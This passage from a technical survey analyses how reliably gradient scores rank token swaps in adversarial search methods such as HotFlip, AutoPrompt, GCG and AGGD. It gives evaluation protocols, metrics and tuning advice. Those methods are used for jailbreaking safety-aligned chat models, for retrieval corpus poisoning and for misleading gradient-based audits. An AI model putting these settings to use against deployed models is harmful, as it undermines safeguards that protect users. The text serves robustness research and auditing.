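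Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test for "unargmaxable" tokens, which can never rank first. They found none in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, mostly rare or garbled fragments of text. For 10,000 random vectors, they expect no unargmaxable tokens above about 30 dimensions. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used Grivas et al.'s code on two more language models and also found none.

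Gradient scores use input embeddings, which only some models share with the output embeddings. Tokens strictly inside the hull are probably rare among input embeddings too, since large models have thousands of dimensions and a token has to be surrounded in all of them. A token at a corner of the hull is guaranteed to rank first for some gradient, but that gradient may never occur in a search. In large models, long steps are therefore a more likely cause of bad rankings than the hull.

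### Flat regions and canceling effects

A gradient can also be too small. One cause is the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the others. The model computes them with a softmax, which turns raw values into shares that add up to 1. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, small changes in its raw value barely affect it.

Suppose an attention weight is 0.001. Its slope is also about 0.001, so a linear estimate predicts that raising the raw value by 6.9 would increase the weight to only 0.008, when it would actually increase to about 0.5. As *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes, a small weight α becomes large only when the raw value changes by about log(1/α). A token that would attract a lot of attention can therefore get a score near zero and miss the shortlist.

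*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem with attribution patching on the language model Pythia-12B. Many of the components that the estimate wrongly ranked low were inputs to the attention softmax, and patching them changed the attention weights a lot. Recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the later layers removed many of these misses.

Saturation at the output of a two-class classifier, by contrast, shrinks every score by the same factor, so it leaves their order unchanged. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9999, and the aim is to raise its loss. The gradient of the loss is then the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by −0.0001, which makes every score tiny, even for swaps that would change the answer. The order suffers only if the numbers become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, which creates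 ties. Using the gradient of the log-odds directly avoids this.

Kramár and colleagues describe another way to miss large effects. A change inside a model can affect the output both directly and indirectly, through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent gives −9.9 and a total of +0.1, a tenth of the true value. Opposing contributions are common in transformers. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports them for the gradients in most blocks of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

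### Several positions or several inputs

Adding the scores of two simultaneous swaps leaves out the interaction between them. Suppose the loss is (x₁ + x₂ − 1)², where x₁ and x₂ are one-number embeddings at two positions, both currently 0. Changing only one of them to 1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0, but changing both leaves it at 1.

Each swap scores −2, so the sum predicts a change of −4, but the true change is 0. Curvature contributes 1 to the error at each position, and the interaction between the positions contributes the other 2. In general, the interaction term is δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂, where H₁₂ contains the second derivatives that involve both positions. Testing each swap separately would miss this term, since the two exact changes of −1 add up to −2, so finding the true change requires a run with both swaps in place.

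Interactions make old scores unreliable after a swap. In this example, setting x₁ to 1 changes the gradient at the second position from −2 to 0. Interactions don't affect the ranking of single swaps from the same starting point.

Averaging gradients over a batch can make the error much larger relative to the score, even though averaging adds no error of its own. Suppose the loss on one input is (x − 1)² and on another is (x + 0.8)², and a swap would change x from 0 to 1. The two gradients are −2 and +1.6, so the average score is −0.2. The true changes are −1 and +2.6, an average of +0.8. The error is 1 for both the first input and the batch, but it is half the size of the first input's score and five times the size of the batch score. This happens because the gradients mostly cancel, while the curvature, which is positive on both inputs, does not.

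Kramár and colleagues reduce this kind of cancellation by averaging the absolute values of their estimates. This works for finding components with a large effect in either direction, but finding a universal trigger requires keeping the signs.

### Models altered to mislead gradients

A model's developer can also make the gradients misleading on purpose. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged ordinary BERT classifiers, layer by layer, with a small network trained to have large gradients at chosen tokens, either the first word of the text or stop words such as "the" and "of". They also trained the small network to give every label nearly the same probability, so it had little influence on the predictions. The merged models gave the same prediction as the originals on 99 percent of examples in sentiment analysis and 98 percent in a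 task about whether one sentence follows from another.

In the original sentiment classifier, HotFlip needed to replace only one token to change the prediction for 31.7 percent of examples. In the version with large gradients at the first word, 31.4 percent needed two replacements, because the search usually wasted the first one on that word. The stop-word version disrupted HotFlip more, because the search tried to replace stop words before the words that mattered. Wang and colleagues considered HotFlip nearly useless for analyzing that model.

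Their version of HotFlip, like AllenNLP's, chooses the position by gradient length alone. So the experiment mainly shows that a developer can manipulate this choice, and doesn't measure how well the scores rank tokens at a fixed position. The same trick could also distort that ranking, because the second network adds its own gradient to the score but contributes almost nothing to the true change in loss.

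Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path between two inputs, was much less affected. In the sentiment task, the plain gradient ranked the first word as the most important in 8.3 percent of examples before the change and 99.5 percent after it. With integrated gradients, the figure rose only from 2.2 to 2.8 percent, though it reached 47.8 percent when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients. For an auditor who doesn't trust the developer, exact re-evaluation is a safer check on any given swap because it uses only the model's outputs. It can't recover a swap that the misleading gradients kept off the shortlist, so the auditor also needs candidates chosen without gradients.

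## Measuring how often the top candidates help

Curvature, long steps and flat regions can all make a ranking wrong. Measuring how often this happens requires running the model on many swaps and comparing the true loss changes with the gradient scores. Only a few papers have done this, with different models and measures. In some of their results the gradient often finds the best token, and in others its ranking looks almost random.

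### A test protocol

A test of the ranking takes five steps:

1. Take inputs from the task that the ranking will serve, and save the state of a search at several points, such as the start, the middle and the end. Improvements usually get rarer as the loss falls, so a test on starting inputs alone can make the scores look too good.
2. At each saved state, pick one or more editable positions at random. Score every permitted token there and store the whole ranking.
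3. Run the model on every permitted token at that position to get the true loss changes. If that takes too long, test the whole shortlist and a random sample of the other tokens.
4. Compare the two orders at each position, then average over positions.
5. Repeat the comparison with the tokens in random order, to see what chance alone would give.

Testing every token in the vocabulary is feasible for a few positions. Ben-Tov and Sharif timed a search that ran about 256,000 exact tests an hour on a 12-billion-parameter model. At that rate, testing a 32,000-token vocabulary at one position takes seven and a half minutes, and testing it at four positions in each of 20 inputs takes ten hours.

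Testing a random sample takes far less time and shows how the improvement rate changes from the top of the ranking to the bottom, but it can't show how often the best token reaches the shortlist. A sample of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has only a 3 percent chance of containing the best one. Ranks within the sample are also misleading, because a token that the gradient ranks 5,000th in the vocabulary would come about 156th in the sample.

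Testing random tokens from outside a shortlist gives a loose upper limit on how many better tokens the shortlist misses. Suppose the shortlist has 64 tokens, and none of 1,000 random tokens from outside it beats its best member. Then, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than about 0.3 percent of the outside tokens are better than that member. In a vocabulary of 32,000, that could still be about 96 tokens.

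Results from the same input are not independent, because its positions share a context and neighboring steps of a search share most of their tokens. Margins of error should therefore reflect the number of separate inputs, since a thousand positions from five inputs provide less evidence about a new input than a thousand positions from different inputs would.

### Five measures

In the five-candidate example, the gradient ranks the tokens A, D, B, C, E, and the true order is B, C, D, with A and E tied for last. These are the main ways to compare the two orders, with their values for that example.

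| Measure | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | How often the token with the best score is truly the best | 0 |
| Recall at k | How often the truly best token is among the k best scores | 0 for k = 1 or 2, 1 from k = 3 |
| Improvement rate | The share of candidates that lower the loss | 0 of the top two, 1 of the top three, 2 of all five |
| Rank correlation | How well the two orders agree overall | −0.10 |
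| Loss given up | The loss after the top-scored swap minus the loss after the best swap | 4 |

Top-1 accuracy is the same as recall at 1. Li and colleagues point out in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples* that if gradients accurately reflected the effects of swaps, a shortlist of one token would be enough. Gradients don't, so the shortlist has to be longer, and recall at larger values of k shows how long.

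An improvement rate means little without a comparison. In the example, one of the top three candidates lowers the loss (33 percent), compared with two of all five (40 percent), so a random pick from the top three is less likely to help than a random pick from all five.

The rank correlation is Spearman's, the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. A and E tie for last in the true order, so each gets rank 4.5. After subtracting the mean rank of 3, the predicted ranks of A, D, B, C and E become −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their true ranks become 1.5, 0, −2, −1 and 1.5. The products of the paired values add up to −1. Dividing by √(10 × 9.5), where 10 and 9.5 are the sums of squares of the two lists, gives −0.10.

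This correlation depends heavily on which candidates are compared. Removing E, which the gradient correctly ranks below B, C and D, lowers it to −0.8.

The loss given up is 4 because A raises the loss by 3 and B would lower it by 1. Testing more candidates exactly reduces this to 1.125 if the search takes the better of the top two, and to zero if it takes the best of the top three. A search that can also keep the current token gives up only 1 when it tests A alone or A and D, because both would raise the loss.

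The right measure depends on how someone uses the scores. For someone who accepts the top-scored swap without testing it, the relevant measure is the loss given up by not choosing the best swap. Someone who tests the top 256 candidates at a position needs recall at 256, and the order within those 256 doesn't affect the result.

### How often the gradient finds the best swap

The most direct measurement comes from document retrieval. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) searched for token swaps that make a passage match many queries at once, and compared each swap's true rank with its rank by the gradient estimate. The gradient identified the correct top token 9 percent of the time and a token within the top ten 58 percent of the time.

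These figures appear in a chart caption, without the name of the model or the number of tests. The paper's main experiments use five retrievers (two versions of Contriever, two of DPR, and ANCE) and 30-token passages, so the figures probably come from one or more of these. Their precision depends on the number of tests. With 100 independent tests, for example, a result of 9 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 16 percent.

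The 58 percent figure is also ambiguous. It could be recall at 10, the share of cases in which the truly best token is among the gradient's top ten, or it could be the share in which the gradient's first choice is among the ten truly best tokens. In the five-candidate example, using a top three instead of a top ten, the best token, B, is among the gradient's top three, but the gradient's first choice, A, is not among the three best tokens. Only the first meaning is useful to someone who tests a whole shortlist.

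A third uncertainty is how many tokens each ranking contained. If it was a full vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, a random order would put the best token first 0.003 percent of the time and in the top ten 0.03 percent of the time, so the gradient would be thousands of times better than chance. If the ranking covered only the 150 candidates that the search tests at each step, those figures would be 0.7 and 6.7 percent, and the gradient would be about ten times better than chance. Either way, the scores are informative, but a search that always chose the top-scoring token would miss the best swap nine times out of ten.

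Su and colleagues also ran a better documented test on Contriever. They chose 150 candidates for a 30-token passage in three ways: the five top-scoring tokens at every position, the 150 top-scoring tokens at one random position, and random tokens. Across 400 samples, the first set contained the best candidate more than 85 percent of the time, and the second less than 13 percent of the time. With ANCE and another version of Contriever, the first set's share rose above 92 percent.

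This supports taking a few top tokens from many positions rather than many tokens from one. It is weaker evidence about how accurate the ranking is, because the best candidate here seems to be the best of those the three methods proposed, which may not be the best possible swap. Also, a set limited to one of 30 positions would miss most of the best swaps even if the scores were perfect.

### Sign and size

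None of these figures shows whether the estimated changes have the right sign or size. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, give a few examples from a small film review classifier. To protect personal data, they alter texts so that models trained on them learn nothing useful. They look for the word swap that most lowers the training loss, and accept the best-scored swap that meets their constraints without testing its exact effect.

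Reportedly, the estimates generally had the right sign, but their sizes were far off. The table shows one result for an untrained model and two for a model that had learned to rely on a symbol marking each label.

| State of the model | True loss change | Estimated change | True change ÷ estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | −0.0098 | −0.0004 | 25 |
| Relies on the symbol | −0.3675 | −0.0012 | 306 |
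| Relies on the symbol | −0.4191 | −0.0379 | 11 |

The estimates are too small in all three cases, whereas the top score in the five-candidate example greatly overestimated the improvement. Curvature may not be the only reason, because the paper uses the shorter formula, which omits the current token's term, even to compare swaps at different positions. Its results are therefore not full estimates of the loss change. Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the size of a score can be wrong by a factor of hundreds even when its sign is right.

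### Ranking a whole vocabulary

In *Functional Homotopy*, Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) ran the full version of the protocol on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They chose four random positions in the editable part of each of 20 prompts. At each position they tried all 32,000 tokens, or 128,256 for Llama-3, and ranked them by the true loss. This gave 80 complete rankings per model and took more than ten million exact tests for Llama-3.

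They compared the rankings with a measure called rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical orders. It takes the share of tokens that the two lists have in common among their first d places, does this for every depth d, and averages the results. The gradient did barely better than a random order:

| Model | Gradient ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.517 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.506 | 0.50 |
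| Mistral-v0.3 | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 0.507 | 0.50 |

For image models, where a change to the input can be tiny, the paper cites typical values above 0.90.

At first sight this rules out anything like the 9 and 58 percent from retrieval. But the random scores of 0.50 reveal how little the measure depends on the top of the list. Its general formula is

RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A_d

where A_d is the shared fraction at depth d and p, a number below 1, sets how fast the weights fall. Two random orders of N tokens share a fraction d/N on average. With p = 0.9, which concentrates the weight on roughly the first ten places, random orders of 32,000 tokens would score about 0.0003. A score of 0.50 is what results when every depth from 1 to 32,000 has about the same weight, because the average of d/N is then one half.

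With equal weights, even a perfect top ten barely raises the score. If the gradient ranked the ten best of 32,000 tokens in the right order and the rest at random, the score would rise only from 0.500 to 0.502. A perfect top 100 would bring it to about 0.516. The four models' scores are therefore compatible with both very good and very bad recall at 10.

They do show that the order of the whole vocabulary is close to random. If the agreement is spread evenly through the list, a score of 0.517 corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.07. This matters less for a search than it seems, because most tokens are ones nobody would choose, and their relative order has no effect.

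### Order inside a shortlist

In *Faster-GCG*, Li and colleagues looked only at tokens that had already reached the shortlist. They ran a GCG search with a single editable token for 100 steps. At every tenth step they recorded the 64 tokens with the best gradient scores, ran the model on all of them, and ranked them again by the true loss. This gave 640 pairs of ranks. The agreement between the two was 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 a complete reversal. (A penalty on distant tokens raised it to 0.285.)

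Their measure is the concordance correlation coefficient, which statisticians use to check whether two instruments give the same readings:

ρ_c = 2σ_xy / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²)

Here σ_xy is the covariance of the two variables, σ_x² and σ_y² are their variances, and μ_x and μ_y are their means. Unlike ordinary correlation, concordance falls when one variable is consistently larger or more spread out than the other. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the estimates are 2, 4 and 6, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the concordance is 0.36.

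For ranks this difference disappears. When both variables rank the same n tokens without ties, each contains the numbers from 1 to n exactly once. The means are therefore equal, and so are the variances. With σ² for the shared variance, the formula becomes

ρ_c = 2σ_xy / 2σ² = σ_xy / σ²

This is Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation between ranks. The ten shortlists are the same length, so if there were no ties, their ranks all have the same mean and variance, and the combined figure of 0.044 is the average of the ten Spearman correlations.

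So the effective sample is smaller than 640. A random order of 64 tokens typically gives a correlation about 0.13 away from zero, and the average of ten such correlations is typically about 0.04 away. The result is about as far from zero as chance would produce. The ten lists may not be fully independent either, because a search with one editable token can return to the same few tokens repeatedly. The test supports the conclusion that the order within these shortlists was weak, but it can't distinguish a weak relationship from none.

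It also leaves out every token ranked below 64th. Even if the order within a shortlist is random, its tokens can still be far better than the rest of the vocabulary.

### Where the improvements are

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, tested swaps both within a shortlist and across the whole vocabulary of the same model. They searched for short prompts that strongly activate chosen features of Gemma 2 2B, Google's language model with about two billion parameters. The loss is the negative of the activation, so a swap that lowers the loss activates the feature more.

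For each of 50 features, the researchers took the prompts saved during the most and the least successful of six earlier GCG searches. From these prompts, they drew 64 new swaps at random from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient scores, and another 64, without using the gradient, from tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that point in the text. Both sets started from the same prompts, so differences between them did not come from one set having a better starting prompt. The researchers then recorded the gradient rank of every swap that increased the activation.

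Inside the shortlist, these improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, so a token near 1,000th place was about as likely to help as one near the top. But the best-ranked tokens produced larger improvements on average, so they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

The top and bottom halves of a shortlist can contain equally many improvements even when the top half has a much larger total gain. Suppose the top half contains nine swaps that each gain 0.01 and one that gains 1, while the bottom half contains ten swaps that each gain 0.01. The total gain is 1.09 in the top half and 0.10 in the bottom half. GCG keeps only the best swap it tests, so the one large gain matters more to that search than all the others together. A rank correlation would barely reflect this gain because it gives the swap no extra weight for its size.

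Cardoso and colleagues also drew tokens evenly from the whole vocabulary, and in this sample the better-ranked parts did contain more improvements. The scores therefore helped separate promising tokens from poor ones across the vocabulary, although they were of little use for predicting which of the top 1,024 would be improvements. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the top 1,024 are only the best-scored 0.4 percent.

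The tokens drawn from the model's own predictions gave a third pattern. Many of the tokens that increased the activation had good gradient ranks, and others were spread fairly evenly through the middle ranks, but a second cluster appeared at the very bottom. Most of that cluster was punctuation and formatting tokens, which a shortlist of the top-ranked tokens would never include.

Tokens in last place normally have large positive scores, so the estimate for these swaps probably had the wrong sign and predicted clear harm. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the gradient systematically undervalues some tokens. The size of the effect is less certain, because the chart shows the number of improvements at each rank but not their share of the tokens tested. Models often predict punctuation, so the sample may simply have included many punctuation tokens. The other two tests used an even sample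 of tokens, so their counts don't have this problem.

A check of a ranking should cover its bottom as well as its top. Punctuation tokens are worth testing in full as a separate group, because the vocabulary has so few that a random sample will contain few of them.

### Why a useful score can look useless in a shortlist

The results from Gemma illustrate what statisticians call range restriction. When people select cases by a score and examine only those cases, the score varies little among them but its errors are as large as before, so it can explain little of the remaining difference.

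Twelve invented tokens show this in its simplest form. The gradient ranks them from 1 to 12, and exact tests give these true ranks:

| Gradient ranks | True ranks, in the same order | Rank correlation in this group |
|---|---|---:|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 5, 7 | 0 |
| 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10, 12, 9, 11 | 0 |

The rank correlation is 0.90 over all twelve tokens but zero within the top four. A researcher who tested only a shortlist of four would conclude that the gradient was worthless, even though its top four were the best four of the twelve tokens.

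In a real vocabulary the groups have no sharp borders, but the same thing happens gradually. Suppose that scores and true loss changes follow a joint normal distribution, with a correlation of R over the whole vocabulary. Let u be the spread of the scores in the shortlist divided by their spread in the vocabulary. The correlation within the shortlist is then

r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

For the best-scored 64 of 32,000 tokens, u is about 0.27. The same assumptions also give the chance that the truly best token is in the shortlist, which would be 0.2 percent for a random one:

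| Correlation over the vocabulary | Correlation in the top 64 | Recall at 64 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 75% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the order within the shortlist looks close to random, but the best token is about 90 times as likely to be in the shortlist as it would be by chance. By the same formula, the 0.044 from *Faster-GCG* would match a correlation of about 0.16 over the vocabulary. This estimate is rough, because real loss changes are unlikely to be normally distributed and the margin of error around 0.044 includes zero. Still, the calculation shows that a figure measured inside a shortlist can't be used to judge the quality of the whole ranking.

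Any report of such a figure therefore has to include the length of the shortlist. Correlations over the top 64, the top 1,024 and all tokens are not comparable with one another, because longer lists include a wider range of scores. If a new method changes which tokens are in the shortlist as well as their order, a higher correlation inside the list doesn't prove that the list has better tokens. Recall at k and the best true loss change in the list measure that directly.

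Range restriction can't explain the near-random rankings in *Functional Homotopy*, because those rankings covered entire vocabularies. Differences between the models and tasks may be part of the reason. The retrieval loss is the negative average dot product between the passage's vector and the query vectors, so all of its curvature comes from the encoder. The chat models had to give a high probability to a whole target phrase, which depends on many predictions at once.

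Part of the conflict may also come from the measure, since a good top ten would barely raise rank-biased overlap when the weights are nearly equal. The 80 complete rankings that Wang and colleagues computed for each model are enough to check this, because recall at 10, 64 and 256 can be calculated from them without running the models again.

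## Re-evaluating a shortlist and sampling from it

A shortlist can contain good tokens even when their order within it is close to random, so most searches choose between them by exact re-evaluation. At a single position, this takes three steps:

1. Compute the gradient scores and keep the k best tokens.
2. Run the model on each of the k changed inputs to get the true losses.
3. Make the swap with the lowest loss if that loss is below the current one. Otherwise, keep the current token.

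In the five-candidate example, the current loss is 1 and the gradient ranks the tokens A, D, B, C, E. The result depends on k:

| k | Tokens tested | Losses after the swap | Outcome |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | No swap, loss stays at 1 |
| 2 | A, D | 4, 1.125 | No swap, loss stays at 1 |
| 3 | A, D, B | 4, 1.125, 0 | Swap to B, loss falls to 0 |

Testing each shortlisted token exactly makes up for a poor order within the shortlist, but it can't recover good tokens that were left out. With k = 3, the search picks B even though B has the worst score of the three. With k = 2, it never runs the model on B or C, so it misses the improvement from B and leaves the position unchanged. When a search tests the whole shortlist, its chance of finding the best token at a position equals the recall at k. If the 58 percent that Su and colleagues report for retrieval is recall at 10, testing ten tokens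 instead of accepting the first would raise this chance from 9 to 58 percent.

### Testing one position at a time

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, used exact re-evaluation to search for inputs that make a dialogue model give a chosen reply. At each position, they ran the model on the 100 tokens with the best gradient scores, made a swap only if it lowered the loss, and then computed a new gradient for the next position. They made up to 50 passes through the input, stopping early if a pass brought no improvement, and restarted from ten random inputs. Two of the models had vocabularies of 10,000 and 30,000 words, so 100 tokens were 1 percent or less of each vocabulary.

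When the targets were a list of ordinary replies, longer shortlists and more random starts both raised the success rate at first, but it leveled off at about 60 percent. He and Glass conclude that the gradient narrows the search effectively. The model had given these replies on test data, so a suitable input exists for each, although it may be longer than the search allowed. Many of the remaining failures may therefore come from changing only one token at a time, which a longer shortlist can't fix.

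Wallace and colleagues varied k, the number of candidates tested, on a sentiment classifier with a five-token trigger, keeping only one partial solution at each step. Testing several candidates greatly improved the results. In their main experiments they used 20 candidates per position for sentiment and reading comprehension, 40 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 for GPT-2. They kept these numbers low because their hardware was limited, and they expected larger ones to work better.

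AutoPrompt also tests a full shortlist of k tokens at one position per step, which takes k forward passes for each input in the batch. The shortlists had 10 or 100 tokens for sentiment and 10 or 50 for sentence pairs. Even with these short lists, testing different settings for the sentiment task took two days on eight GPUs.

### Sampling from many positions

A search can also spread its tests over all positions at once. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, do this in GCG by testing a random sample of the shortlisted swaps. With their usual settings, one step works as follows:

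1. Run one forward and one backward pass, and score every token at each of the 20 editable positions.
2. Keep the 256 best-scored tokens at each position, which gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random. For each one, pick a position and then one of its 256 tokens, all with equal probability.
4. Run the model on the 512 changed inputs.
5. Move to the input with the lowest loss and start the next step from there.

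A full search has 500 steps, so it runs 256,000 exact tests.

Testing a random tenth of the shortlisted swaps usually still finds one of the best. If the 512 tested swaps are all different, the best of them ranks tenth among the 5,120 on average, and the chance of missing all of the best 1 percent is about 0.5 percent. These figures don't depend on how well the gradient orders the shortlist, because the draw ignores that order.

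Step 5 doesn't check that the new loss is lower than the current one. If all 512 swaps raise the loss, the search still makes the one that raises it least. This can help the search leave an input that no tested swap improves, but the last input may not be the best, so a program should store the best input it has found so far.

The main difference from AutoPrompt is that GCG doesn't choose a position in advance. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods' loss on an exact target text, using the same shortlist length, batch size and number of steps. On Vicuna-7B, the final loss was 0.1 with GCG and 0.5 with AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 0.3 with GCG and 0.9 with AutoPrompt.

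This comparison may overstate the benefit of using all positions. One position has only 256 shortlisted tokens, so if AutoPrompt ran 512 tests there, at least half repeated another test in the same step.

Spreading the tests across positions still reduces the risk of spending a step on a position where no swap helps. Suppose that only four of the 20 positions allow any improvement, and that 10 percent of the shortlisted tokens at those four lower the loss. A search that tests one random position per step wastes 80 percent of its steps. GCG's 512 draws include about 102 at the four useful positions, and about ten of those lower the loss.

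Testing tokens from across the shortlist protects against poor ranking within it. In Cardoso and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2, improvements were spread almost evenly over the top 1,024 ranks, so a search that always tested the top 20 would miss most of them. Sampling at random also gives a token missed at one step another chance at the next.

### Weighting the draw by rank

Uniform draws ignore any useful information in the order of the shortlist. In *Faster-GCG*, Li and colleagues instead give better-ranked tokens a higher chance. The token at rank r in a shortlist of k has probability

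P(r) ∝ (k + 1 − r)^(1/τ)

where τ is called the temperature. A very high temperature makes all tokens equally likely, and a low one concentrates the draws at the top. At zero, the search simply takes the top-ranked tokens at each position.

Li and colleagues compared four temperatures on Llama-2-7B with 100 target texts, 500 steps, 64 tests per step and shortlists of 32 tokens. The formula gives the shares of draws in this table:

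| Temperature | Draws that go to rank 1 | Draws that go to ranks 1 to 5 | Final loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (strictly top-ranked) | about 25% | 100% | 0.292 |
| 0.1 | 29% | 84% | 0.268 |
| 0.3 | 13% | 52% | 0.289 |
| Infinite (uniform) | 3% | 16% | 0.309 |

At temperature zero, the search takes the top four tokens at each of the 20 positions and cuts the resulting 80 swaps to 64. This gave a lower loss than uniform sampling, but a temperature of 0.1 did better than both. At 0.1, the search tests mostly top-ranked tokens but can still sample others.

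To judge how much of this is noise, Li and colleagues ran a variant of their method three times on ten of the targets. The average loss had a standard deviation of 0.020, from which they infer about 0.006 for all 100 targets. By this rough estimate, a temperature of 0.1 is probably better than the others, but the results for 0 and 0.3 are too close to tell which is better.

All four runs also used a penalty on distant tokens to improve the ranking. Without the penalty, a temperature of 0.1 gave a final loss of 0.347, barely below the 0.350 of ordinary GCG. This fits the earlier finding that the penalty brings the order within a shortlist much closer to the true order, since favoring the top ranks helps only if they contain better tokens.

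### A few tokens at every position

Su and colleagues' method, approximate greedy gradient descent (AGGD), chooses which swaps to test without random draws. It tests the five best-scored tokens at each of 30 positions and makes the best swap if it lowers the loss. If none does, the next step tests the tokens ranked 6th to 10th at every position, the step after that tests those ranked 11th to 15th, and so on until a swap lowers the loss. The search then returns to the top five.

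With groups of two tokens, this rule solves the five-candidate example in two steps. The search tests A and D first, and both fail, so it tests B and C next and finds B. A search with a fixed shortlist of two would test A and D again.

Su and colleagues compare AGGD with a version of HotFlip that spends all 150 tests of a step on one random position. This version can pick a position where it has just found no improvement, and it takes about 120 steps on average to try all 30 positions. If none of the shortlists contains an improvement, it keeps repeating the same tests.

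AGGD's advantage was less consistent over complete searches of 2,000 steps than in the earlier test of single candidate sets. The table shows the percentage of new queries for which the optimized passage appeared in a retriever's top 20 results, averaged over four runs. NQ and MS MARCO are collections of search questions.

| Retriever | NQ: AGGD | NQ: HotFlip | MS MARCO: AGGD | MS MARCO: HotFlip |
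|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ANCE | 80.9 | 65.7 | 93.6 | 76.2 |
| Contriever | 92.5 | 91.1 | 85.5 | 83.7 |
| Contriever-MS | 63.5 | 58.4 | 24.4 | 22.7 |
| DPR-mul | 6.9 | 5.4 | 12.8 | 9.9 |
| DPR-nq | 2.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 5.8 |

AGGD does better in nine of the ten comparisons, but only the differences for ANCE are large compared with the variation between runs. For Contriever-MS on MS MARCO, the standard deviation of AGGD's result was 17 percentage points, so a lead of less than two points is weak evidence of a real difference.

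Su and colleagues also tested the passages on queries from five other collections. For Contriever passages optimized on NQ, HotFlip did better on four of the five. These results depend on more than the search, because a passage with a very low loss on the training queries may overfit them and work less well on others.

AGGD can eventually reach any token by moving down the ranking, but with a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens and groups of five, covering every token would take 6,500 steps without a single success. That is more than three times the length of these searches, so in practice AGGD can still miss a token that the gradient ranks very low.

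### Choosing the shortlist length and the number of tests

The total number of exact tests is the number of steps times the number of swaps tested per step (the batch size). For a fixed total, larger batches find a better swap at each step but leave fewer steps. Li and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with batch sizes of 64 and 512. The final loss was 0.350 with 64 and 0.247 with 512, but the time per search rose from 7 to 49 minutes. The search with 512 ran eight times as many tests in total, so the result doesn't show which batch size is better for the same total.

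The improvement rate gives a way to choose the batch size. If a share p of the candidates lowers the loss, the chance that at least one of B random tests finds an improvement is

1 − (1 − p)^B

A search needs 59 tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one helpful candidate when 5 percent of the candidates help, and 598 tests when 0.5 percent do. Improvements usually become rarer as the loss falls, so it makes sense to start with small batches and enlarge them when steps begin to fail.

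For the shortlist length, there is a trade-off between recall and coverage. A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the best token, but with a fixed batch size the search tests a smaller share of it. The chance that a step tests the best token at a given position is approximately

recall at k × share of the shortlist tested

The table shows the results of this calculation for about 512 tests over 20 positions. Like the earlier recall calculation, it assumes 32,000 tokens and normally distributed scores that have a correlation of 0.5 with the true loss changes.

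| k | Recall at k | Share of the shortlist tested | Chance of testing the best token |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 64 | 18% | 40% | 7% |
| 256 | 35% | 10% | 3.5% |

Going from 64 to 256 tokens quadruples the shortlist but only doubles its recall, so a single step is less likely to test the best token. If the gradient ranked the top 256 tokens in random order, recall would grow in proportion to k, and all three lengths would do equally well. On these assumptions, a long shortlist never helps in a single step.

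Testing lower-ranked tokens can help over many steps, because a search that has tried the top 25 tokens at every position without success can find an improvement only further down the ranking. GCG reaches these tokens by drawing at random from a long shortlist, and AGGD by moving to the next group of tokens. A search can also start with a short list and lengthen it only when progress stops. Readers who have measured recall on their own task can use their figures in the table instead of the assumed ones.

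Extra random starts also use up tests. Wallace and colleagues found that their restarts all ended at a similar loss, so testing more candidates per step would probably have used the same computation better. Restarts did help in He and Glass's experiment until the success rate leveled off, so a few are worth trying before deciding.

### Avoiding repeated tests

GCG keeps no record of earlier tests, so it sometimes runs the model on the same sequence twice. Li and colleagues found that 5.9 percent of GCG's tests repeated an earlier one. They measured this in five searches of 100 steps, with 64 tests per step and shortlists of 32 tokens, so the share may differ with GCG's usual settings.

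The same swap can also be drawn twice within a step, because each draw is independent in the procedure as Zou and colleagues write it. Of 512 draws from 5,120 swaps, about 25 repeat an earlier draw.

The five-candidate example shows how a search can cycle. Suppose it tests the two best-scored tokens and, like GCG, always moves to the better one. It tests A and D and moves to D, which raises the loss from 1 to 1.125. At D the gradient is (2, 0.5), and the two best-scored tokens are E and the original token. Their losses are 4 and 1, so the search returns to the original token, tests A and D again, and never reaches B.

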